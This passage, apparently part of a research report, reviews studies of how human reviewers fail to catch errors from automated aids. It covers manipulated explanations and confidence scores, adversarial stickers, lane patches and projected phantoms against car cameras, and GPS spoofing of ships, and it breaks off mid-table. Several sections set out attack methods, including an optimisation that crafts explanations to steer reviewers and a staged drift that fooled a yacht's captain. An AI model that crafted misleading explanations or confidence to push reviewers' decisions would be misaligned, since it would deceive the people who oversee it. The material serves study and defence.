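The attacker in this scenario is the organisation that supplies the model, and the target is a customer or regulator deciding whether to approve it. The experiments had no human participants, so the results show only that the explanations were wrong.

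### An accurate explanation that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations persuade people to trust a model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should count in a bail decision. The students objected most to race and gender, and most favored earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model, a list of if-then rules, that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

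In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the rules themselves or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
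| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the decisions of a model that uses it, because other facts can indicate a person's race. If each district had residents of only one racial group, a rule based on district could give the same answers as a rule based on race. An explanation using the district rule would then score perfectly on agreement with the model, the usual measure of a good explanation.

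Each group had about ten students, so one student moved a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is still hard to explain by chance. Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example to ask how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Because all of these students judged a whole model, the experiment is more relevant to the official who approves an aid than to the reviewer who accepts or rejects one of its answers.

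### Explanations fitted to the people who read them

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied individual decisions by recruiting people online for four tasks: judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, and whether a text is toxic. Each participant made 15 decisions while seeing an AI's answer and a feature-attribution explanation.

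The researchers trained a small neural network on these decisions to predict what a person would decide, given the case, the AI's answer and the explanation. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce the decision they wanted:

minimise L(H(x, yₘ, e′), ŷ) over e′, subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(yₘ)

- x is the case, and yₘ is the AI's answer, coded as +1 or −1.
- e′ is the manipulated explanation, with one number e′ᵢ for each feature.
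- H is the neural network that predicts the person's decision.
- ŷ is the decision the attacker wants.
- L is large when H predicts some other decision.

The condition after "subject to" requires the numbers to still add up in favour of the AI's answer. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the genuine explanation gives +0.4 for education, +0.3 for working hours and −0.1 for age. An attacker who wants the reviewer to disagree might show +0.05, +0.04 and −0.06. These numbers still support the AI's answer, but so weakly that the reviewer may reject it.

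The search starts from random numbers and needs no access to the AI, so the finished explanation contains nothing about how the AI reached its answer. The attacker does need records of people's past decisions, but the toxicity model was trained on only about 630 decisions from 42 people.

Li and Yin tried to make participants discriminate, for example by judging men as high earners and women as low earners, and by expecting Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. If participants wrongly predicted that 40 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, and made the same mistake about 20 per cent of the white ones, the gap in false positive rates would be 20 percentage points.

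| Task | People who supplied training data | Accuracy in predicting their decisions | People shown manipulated explanations | Where decisions became less fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | 82 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | 92 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | 71 | False negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | 65 | False positives, weakly (p < 0.1) |

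The comparison group was 603 people who saw genuine LIME or SHAP explanations with the same AI predictions. Each of the four tasks had two fairness measures, and the manipulation clearly worsened only one of them in three tasks and neither in the fourth. The effect is real but less consistent than the paper implies when it states that manipulated explanations "easily" influence people.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as highly as the genuine ones for transparency, usefulness, clarity and other qualities. Li and Yin infer from these similar ratings that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so had nothing to compare it with. A reviewer who had read genuine explanations for months might notice a change.

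### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models explain their answers in sentences, which an attacker can manipulate in more ways than a list of numbers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write short explanations for multiple-choice questions in subjects from medicine to law. The prompts varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

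| Main reason given | Share of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust in AI generally | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People who judged by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Those who drew on their own knowledge trusted right answers clearly more. Across all answers, trust was about 0.4 points higher for right ones, so the nearly equal trust that the paper emphasises appears in only part of the data.

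Participants also chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who knew enough to spot an error would tend to give prior knowledge as the reason. The people who cited the explanation may therefore mostly have been those who could not have told whether the answer was correct, however the explanation was worded.

The results by difficulty fit this reading. (The right-answer figures for medium and hard questions follow from the paper's regression.)

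| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

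On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in fact-driven subjects can easily sound authoritative, while people can scrutinise the reasoning in mathematics or law. Politics and history do not fit that account well, since they are also full of facts. A simpler possibility is that participants knew more about some subjects than others. Trust in right answers varied little between subjects, and most of the variation came from how readily people doubted wrong ones.

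Explanations with a neutral tone and citations or statistics tended to earn the most trust, while flattery and emotional language did worse. The best combination raised trust by 0.91 points over honest explanations. But the design allowed 126 combinations, and each received an average of about 45 ratings for wrong answers, so luck probably explains part of the top combination's lead.

Participants hardly carried trust over from one task to the next, unlike the reviewer in the researchers' earlier timing model. Trust did fall after long runs of answers that a participant had rated 3 or lower, but sceptical people produce more of those runs, so the runs may not have caused the fall.

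#### What the trust ratings can support

Stated trust is only indirect evidence of deference, and a rating of 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale.

Participants had little chance to look anything up. The survey page warned anyone who left it, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. These measures kept participants attentive but also suppressed the independent checking a real reviewer could do. The study therefore provides little evidence about the check rate q, and its results approximate what people believe when they cannot check.

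Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than any organisation would accept from an aid. Participants who noticed the errors had reason to doubt the right answers too, which could have narrowed the gap in trust between right and wrong answers. With an aid that is nearly always right, people would probably trust wrong answers more than they did here. The participants were students and online workers, and only seven had a doctoral or professional degree. Those with a bachelor's or master's degree distinguished right from wrong answers better than those without one, with a gap in trust of nearly 0.6 points compared with about 0.2.

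The experiment also lacked a group that saw wrong answers with no explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanation added. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", and others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model.

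Deceptive AI verdicts accompanied by explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than deceptive verdicts alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, or who trusted AI less, were not reliably protected. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict, which is a flaw reviewers can check for.

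Because participants rated each statement before and after, their ratings are better evidence of influence than a single trust rating. One of the paper's examples raises a doubt about the trivia items. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment contained the same mistake, some people who seemed to be deceived were learning something correct. The findings about headlines do not depend on the trivia items.

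Honest explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

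Many aids show a confidence percentage beside the answer, and reviewers use it to decide how closely to look. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in a breast-cancer task, low scores reduced people's trust and agreement and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. An attacker who replaces a low score with a high one removes that prompt to slow down. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, while explanations did not affect their confidence.

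Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested inaccurate confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in each of three groups of 42, but its average confidence score differed between the groups.

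| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | n/a |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Ten extra points of displayed confidence raised adoption by about 13 points. Misuse, which the researchers defined as adopting wrong advice, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. People still did better with the overconfident AI than alone, but they lost about 40 per cent of the benefit.

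Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. This is unsurprising, because an attentive user would need to know the outcome of about 80 cases before a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy stood out clearly from chance. An attacker can also raise only the scores that matter. Changing 10 scores in 10,000 from 60 to 99 per cent raises the average by less than 0.04 points, so an audit that compares average confidence with average accuracy would not detect it.

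In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. This time, 74 per cent of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected good advice more often. Overall, their results did not significantly improve. An attacker who wants people to abandon a good aid could therefore use disclosure to do so.

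An attacker may not need separate access to the confidence score, because changing the input can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with altered images of digits.

### Who could alter an explanation

An aid's vendor or operator has the easiest access to it, and the best technical evidence concerns attacks by these parties. Slack and colleagues showed that a supplier can disguise a discriminatory model, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a misleading explanation can lead people to approve one. Both studies used models constructed for the research, so they don't show that any company has used these methods.

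Vendors may also adjust what reviewers see in order to help them. Li and Yin used their method to steer people towards the answer that best combined human and AI judgement, which improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. They also describe earlier work that changed displayed confidence scores to help people use AI better. A vendor could present the same techniques as a usability feature, and a customer would struggle to tell from the explanations alone which decisions the vendor was steering reviewers towards.

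An intruder could rewrite the explanation on its way to the screen, or tamper with the model or its standing instructions. Fan and colleagues give a clinical aid and a financial assistant as examples. Both examples are hypothetical, and participants in their study saw explanations that the researchers had prepared. The hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues makes such access more plausible, though they intercepted scans, not explanations.

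The person who supplies an input, such as a patient who submits an image, may have no access to the system. Slack and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered images imperceptibly to produce any saliency map they chose. A saliency map highlights the areas of an image that influenced the classifier's output. In principle, someone could therefore submit a scan whose saliency map draws a radiologist's eye away from a tumour, but this work does not show that radiologists would follow the map. The author of a document can try to dictate a language model's explanation with a hidden instruction.

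## Road and track demonstrations against vehicle cameras

Clinicians and online workers in the earlier experiments had seconds or minutes to consider an AI's answer, but a driver has to catch an AI's error while the car is moving.

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs, finds lane lines and detects obstacles. Some cars only display what the camera recognises, while others use it to steer, accelerate and brake. A car that controls both its steering and its speed under a driver's supervision has Level 2 automation.

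The driver reviews such a system's decisions, but approves them by doing nothing. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that lane-centring systems assume a fully attentive driver who can take over at any moment. The law also holds the driver responsible for the system's mistakes, according to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023). Yet UN steering rules allow systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds.

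Drivers have an advantage over radiologists in that they see the road directly, not through computer systems that an attacker may have broken into. If stickers make the camera read a stop sign as a speed limit, the driver still sees a stop sign. The catch rate c should therefore be high for a driver who is looking and has enough time. An error that the driver notices only after the car has left its lane counts as missed.

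### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern to work from many distances and angles, and shaped it to resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. A classifier that was 91 per cent accurate on ordinary US signs labelled the altered sign a 45 mph limit in all 15 test photographs and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

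The stickers were visible, but the sign was still recognisable as a stop sign, so an attentive driver would still stop, as with an invisible perturbation. The experiment did not test this, since it involved no driver and no driver-assistance system. The researchers filmed the sign with a phone, cropped each image to the sign by hand and gave it to a classifier they had built themselves. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer about 70 per cent of the time.

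A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that such signs worked against detectors, the networks that do both. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

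### The same attacks on cars from 2023 and 2024

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how widely such results apply. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tried them on four popular car models. They designed each attack on two publicly available research networks because carmakers keep their software secret. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, network, car and sign three times.

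| Car | Sign | Car remembers a sign after it disappears | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7 per cent), although the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks moved from one research model to another. Both worked in all three runs, so the stop-sign function of one car on sale in the US was reliably vulnerable to an attack designed without access to it. The researchers informed the manufacturer.

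Wang and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack works independently at each with probability 0.95, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A fake sign needs to be recognised only once, so one that works with probability 0.10 at each of the ten moments succeeds with probability 0.65.

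Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 had no such memory and resisted every attack, while C2 had it and was the only car fooled. The carmakers' networks may differ too much from the research networks for the attacks to carry over. In that case, an attacker who obtained a particular car model's software would have a better chance of fooling it.

The tests also took place at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. A car at normal speed has fewer chances to recognise the sign, so hiding it may be easier than it was in these tests. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars, although their analysis suggests that fake signs are the easier attack.

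### A patch that bends the detected lane

Sato and colleagues studied lane centring, in which a mistake moves the car directly. A neural network finds the lane lines in each camera image, and the software computes a path midway between them and steers the car along it. The system they tested could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so one misread image would move the car sideways by less than a third of a millimetre at 45 mph. An attack therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive images, while the car's own movement changes the view.

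Researchers designed a grey patch, up to 36 metres long, that looks like a dirty road repair. It doesn't alter the real lane lines, so a person would still see the lane correctly. They inserted the patch digitally into recordings of 80 real driving scenes and ran them through OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can fit to ordinary cars. The patch took the car out of its lane in at least 97.5 per cent of the scenes, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Shorter patches worked less often, with a success rate of 66 per cent at 12 metres.

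The evidence that this would work on a road comes in separate pieces:

- A printed patch on a 1:12 scale model of a road made OpenPilot's camera unit call for 24.5 degrees of left steering, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch.
- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.
- In a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph, the researchers fed the false lane data directly into OpenPilot. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in ten out of ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the attack.

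For safety and access reasons, nobody drove a real car over a real patch. All the tests used OpenPilot, and a patch made for one version of its network worked against another version only 63 per cent of the time on average.

The Camry's own safety features did not prevent the collisions. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection that the attack had misled. Automatic emergency braking never engaged. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which would have left a driver who relied on warnings almost no time to act.

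Sato and colleagues also surveyed 100 people with driving experience, most of whom had used lane centring. They showed them still images of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over, without mentioning attacks. Even with the most conspicuous version of the patch, fewer than 25 per cent said they would do so before it took effect. The two subtler versions prompted fewer than 15 per cent to take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as a clean repair patch. Drivers would therefore probably not recognise the danger in advance, but the survey did not test how they would respond once the car began to drift, which is a much stronger cue.

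Patches also affect newer driving software in simulation. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested them on planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a driving path. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, which would match an increase from one collision to two in six cases. Neither planner left the road. These were research systems, so the results are weak evidence about cars on sale.

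### Phantom signs and pedestrians

Attackers can also use flat images that a car treats as real objects. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes creating these "phantoms" with projectors and digital billboards. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected on the road, and stopped in the middle of the road after a stop sign flashed in a billboard advertisement. The Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver, reported false road signs.

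The researchers' project page says the stop sign appeared for 0.125 seconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. At either duration, a driver could easily miss the sign and would then see the car brake for no apparent reason.

A driver who does see a phantom will usually recognise it as a picture. This is less certain for projected lane lines, which *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes as looking authentic to both cameras and people. Convincing false lane lines falsify what the driver sees as well, so a clear view through the windscreen does not protect against them.

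These demonstrations used commercial products, which makes them stronger evidence than attacks on research models. But Nassi and colleagues measured how the systems responded, not how drivers did. They also built a detector that judges whether an object is real from its light, surface, context and depth. In their tests it caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms with no false alarms, and it does not depend on a driver's reaction time.

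Printed pictures can have a similar effect. *bAdvertisement* (2022) embedded road signs in printed advertisements, and a Mobileye 630 PRO detected them as real signs. It also showed a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign, with no attacker involved. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic art, flat pictures that look three-dimensional from one position. In daytime simulations, the attack succeeded every time once the car was seven to eight metres away. A car covers eight metres in 0.9 seconds at 20 mph and in under 0.4 seconds at 50 mph.

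### The driver's time budget

Whether a driver can correct an error depends on how quickly the car becomes dangerous and how quickly the driver responds. Sato and colleagues calculated that a Toyota RAV4 in the middle of its lane has 0.735 metres to spare on each side on a US highway and 0.285 metres on a narrow local road. A car that crosses the highway margin in 0.89 seconds, the average for their default patch, drifts sideways at about 0.83 metres per second.

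The table compares four response times for a car travelling on a highway at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and drifting at that rate. The first two are averages from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, described by Paula and colleagues, in which a sudden crosswind pushed cars towards the oncoming lane.

| Driver | Response time | Distance travelled | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 0.69 s | 21 m | 0.57 m |
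| Supervising automation, same experiment | 1.27 s | 38 m | 1.05 m |
| Supervising automation in a bend, slowest value in the range given by Paula and colleagues | 1.74 s | 52 m | 1.44 m |
| Figure used by Sato and colleagues | 2.5 s | 75 m | 2.1 m |

Only the driver who was already steering responds before the car reaches the lane edge at 0.735 metres. The 2.5-second figure comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers and is meant for braking, so it probably overstates how long steering takes. But Sato and colleagues' conclusion still holds with the shorter times. Researchers also start timing at different moments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

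Response times vary widely between drivers. In the crosswind experiment, the standard deviation for drivers supervising automation was 0.61 seconds. If response times roughly followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of these drivers would start to steer within 0.89 seconds. Fewer would keep the car in its lane, because the car takes time to change direction. At the other extreme, Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed.

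Leaving the lane does not necessarily cause a crash. Two such cars centred in neighbouring lanes are 1.47 metres apart, and a steady drift closes that gap in about 1.8 seconds. An attentive driver who responds in 1.27 seconds might still avoid the other car, but one who responds in 2.5 seconds would not.

A misread speed limit leaves the driver more time to respond. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a drone to project a false sign, and a Mobileye 630 PRO in a moving car reported a limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30. The device only informs the driver, so the error could do harm only if the driver believed it. Suppose a car adjusted its speed to the sign automatically and accelerated at 2 metres per second squared. It would need more than eight seconds to go from 30 to 90 km/h. A driver who responded after 2.5 seconds would be doing 48 km/h, which is too fast for the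 street but correctable. Here the check rate q matters more than reaction time, because a driver who never compares the speed with the surroundings does not benefit from the extra time.

### How supervising drivers responded to failures

A silent failure is one in which automation fails without an alert (*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*). An attack on the camera usually causes a silent failure because the system does not detect that anything is wrong. Paula and colleagues studied failures that arise without an attacker, with 32 people in a driving simulator. The researchers first drove a car with VW's Travel Assist and one with Tesla's Autopilot on a winding road, and found that the warning to take over steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. They then programmed the simulator to behave the same way.

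None of the 32 drivers kept the car out of the oncoming lane, even though they had no distracting task. The failure was realistic and happened in a bend with traffic coming towards them. This is the best evidence here that supervision can fail even when people are trying to supervise. Drivers might do better on a straight road, where it is easier to recover.

In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason, as a phantom might make it do. The driver had to override the braking by pressing the accelerator, the opposite of the usual response to danger. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do this, although the researchers had given half the group the kind of information found in a car's manual. An attacker who causes false braking can therefore put the car at risk of being hit from behind, even if the driver knows the road ahead is clear.

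Experience with the system may increase the risk. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they became familiar with the automation, as the trust model by Fan and colleagues would predict.

Attack studies have usually assumed how drivers would respond instead of testing real drivers. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) simulated a driver who acts 2.5 seconds after an alarm or a noticeable anomaly. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) included interventions by a human driver and emergency braking in its tests of an attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attack caused hazards 142.9 times as often as the methods used for comparison, though a ratio that large can arise when the other methods almost never work. The study also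 stresses the role of drivers and basic safety features in preventing harm.

*Under pressure* exposed people in a simulated automated car to attacks. In one condition, a ransomware message appeared on the car's screen, and in another, the turn signals silently stopped showing. Nine drivers took back control after the ransomware and six after the silent failure, a difference that chance could explain. The car kept driving safely in both cases, so it was reasonable not to take over, and the study does not show how people respond when an attack makes the car swerve.

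In the first version of their paper, from January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind on cars outside research. They thought the risk of being identified deterred attackers, and warned that projecting from a drone or hacking a billboard would lower that risk. A phantom leaves no trace at the scene, so investigators could mistake an attack for an ordinary fault or a driver's error. Since October 2022, UN rules have required newly produced cars to record what their assistance systems did in the five seconds before a collision. Such a record could show that the car braked by itself, but not necessarily what its camera captured.

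## Field trials and accident reports on false ship and aircraft positions

A driver can check a car's movements against the road ahead, but a ship's officer at night or a pilot in cloud may see nothing that shows where they are, so they rely on a receiver that calculates their position from satellite signals. If the signals are false, the position is wrong, and an autopilot that uses it will steer the wrong course.

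Most of this equipment involves no machine learning. The receiver calculates a position by solving equations, and the autopilot steers back towards a planned line whenever that position strays from it. The equipment is relevant here because crews have a much longer record of trusting wrong positions than of trusting AI aids, and official investigators have examined some of the accidents in detail. The reviewer on a ship is the officer of the watch, who supervises the autopilot and takes over if something goes wrong.

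### How a receiver finds its position

GPS and similar satellites broadcast signals that carry the time and the satellite's own position. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance, so it needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + d, for i = 1 to 4

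- ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, and sᵢ is that satellite's position.
- x is the receiver's position, which has three unknown coordinates.
- d is the error from the receiver's clock, the fourth unknown.

A radio signal travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second. An attacker who transmits imitation signals with slightly altered timing can therefore shift the position a receiver calculates by a chosen distance.

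Spoofing means sending a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real, whereas jamming drowns the true signals in noise so that the receiver loses its position. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil GPS signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and has no encryption or authentication.

Attackers can combine jamming and spoofing. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes the sequence in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. Strong noise first blocks the true signals. The receiver then searches for satellites again and locks on to false signals that are stronger than the noise.

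Ships broadcast their position, heading and speed over a radio network called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. The position usually comes from the ship's satellite receiver, and AIS does not verify it. A ship whose receiver is spoofed can therefore mislead nearby ships as well as its own crew, and a crew can also broadcast a false position on purpose.

The catch rate c depends on which instrument the officer checks. A backup GPS receiver picks up the same false signals, so comparing it with the main receiver does not reveal the error. Radar images of the coast, depth readings and landmarks do not depend on satellites, so they can reveal it.

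### Steering a yacht with false signals

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to take control of the course of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They had been invited aboard and sent the signals from a transmitter about the size of a briefcase on the upper deck. The false signals slowly overpowered the real ones at the yacht's GPS antennas and, according to UT Austin, set off no alarm.

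The researchers then made the yacht's displayed position drift sideways, as if a current were pushing it. The captain steered back until the display showed the yacht on its planned route again. Because the drift was false, each correction took the yacht further off course in the opposite direction.

The attack had three stages:

1. The false position drifted at 0.5 metres per second, about one knot, until the yacht was 200 metres off its line. At that rate this takes about seven minutes.
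2. The drift rose to 2 metres per second until the yacht was 700 metres off.
3. The false drift stopped, and the yacht continued parallel to its planned route.

At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots, a captain can cancel a drift of 0.5 metres per second by turning about four degrees, an ordinary correction for wind or current. Cancelling the faster drift takes a turn of about 15 degrees. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* reports that the chart display showed a straight line while people on board could see a pronounced curve in the wake. Todd Humphreys, who led the experiment, said they could all feel the ship turn.

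The experiment shows that a captain who makes reasonable corrections to a false position will steer the ship where the attacker wants. The crew supported the experiment, so it does not show whether an unsuspecting officer would have noticed the turn. The attackers also had an easy position, a few metres from the antennas.

Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether a computer could detect the attack using instruments that most ships already have. Their program compared the GPS position with the one expected from the ship's heading, speed and handling. They ran it afterwards on the recorded data, using an assumed speed because the yacht's speed log was broken. It missed the slow stage but detected the fast stage in time in four of five runs, each of which started the tests at a different moment.

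If the program tests too often, the position has barely moved since the last test and nothing looks unusual, but if it tests too rarely, the ship may be in danger before the next test. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that even with the best interval, and a setting that allows about one false alarm a month, the worst-case attack would take a ship 3 kilometres off course undetected about two times in three. The chance was about 90 per cent with a 200-metre limit, as on a narrow harbour approach, and close to zero at 7 kilometres.

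### How often to take an independent fix

Officers can limit the damage by regularly taking a fix, a measurement of the ship's position, that does not use satellites. If a false drift has speed v and the time between independent fixes is T, the error can grow to at most

E = v × T

before the next fix exposes it. A false drift of 0.5 knots is about 0.26 metres per second. It puts the ship about 150 metres off course in 10 minutes and one nautical mile (1,852 metres) off in two hours. The table adds the two drift speeds from the yacht trial.

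| Time between independent fixes | 0.5 knots | 0.5 m/s (slow stage) | 2 m/s (fast stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 46 m | 90 m | 360 m |
| 10 minutes | 154 m | 300 m | 1,200 m |
| 1 hour | 926 m | 1,800 m | 7,200 m |
| 2 hours | 1,852 m | 3,600 m | 14,400 m |

Navigators working on paper charts traditionally take a fix at least once an hour, and as often as every three minutes in difficult waters. Bhatti and Humphreys treat 1 metre per second as the fastest drift that could pass for the effect of wind and current. At that rate, a ship with a shoal 400 metres to one side would need an independent fix about every six minutes, and more often in practice, because fixes have errors and large ships turn slowly.

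The formula assumes that the officer can take such a fix and will believe it. Radar cannot reach the coast from far out at sea. Closer in, tides and imprecise charts often make radar images line up poorly with the chart even when nothing is wrong, so many crews do not trust the comparison.

### A cruise ship 17 miles from where its officers thought it was

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. No attacker was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the accident to a loose antenna cable and a crew that relied too much on automation.

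About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable separated and the GPS receiver lost the satellites. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily towards the west-southwest. When the ship grounded about 33 hours later, it was about 17 nautical miles off its route, an average drift of about 0.5 knots.

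The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. Both positions now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed even though both were wrong.

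The officers checked the position by plotting it by hand every hour, as the master had ordered, but they copied the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so in the notation of the earlier sections, q was high and c was zero. A separate receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had made deliberate comparisons.

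As the ship approached the coast, the officers had other chances to notice.

| Time | Sign that something was wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
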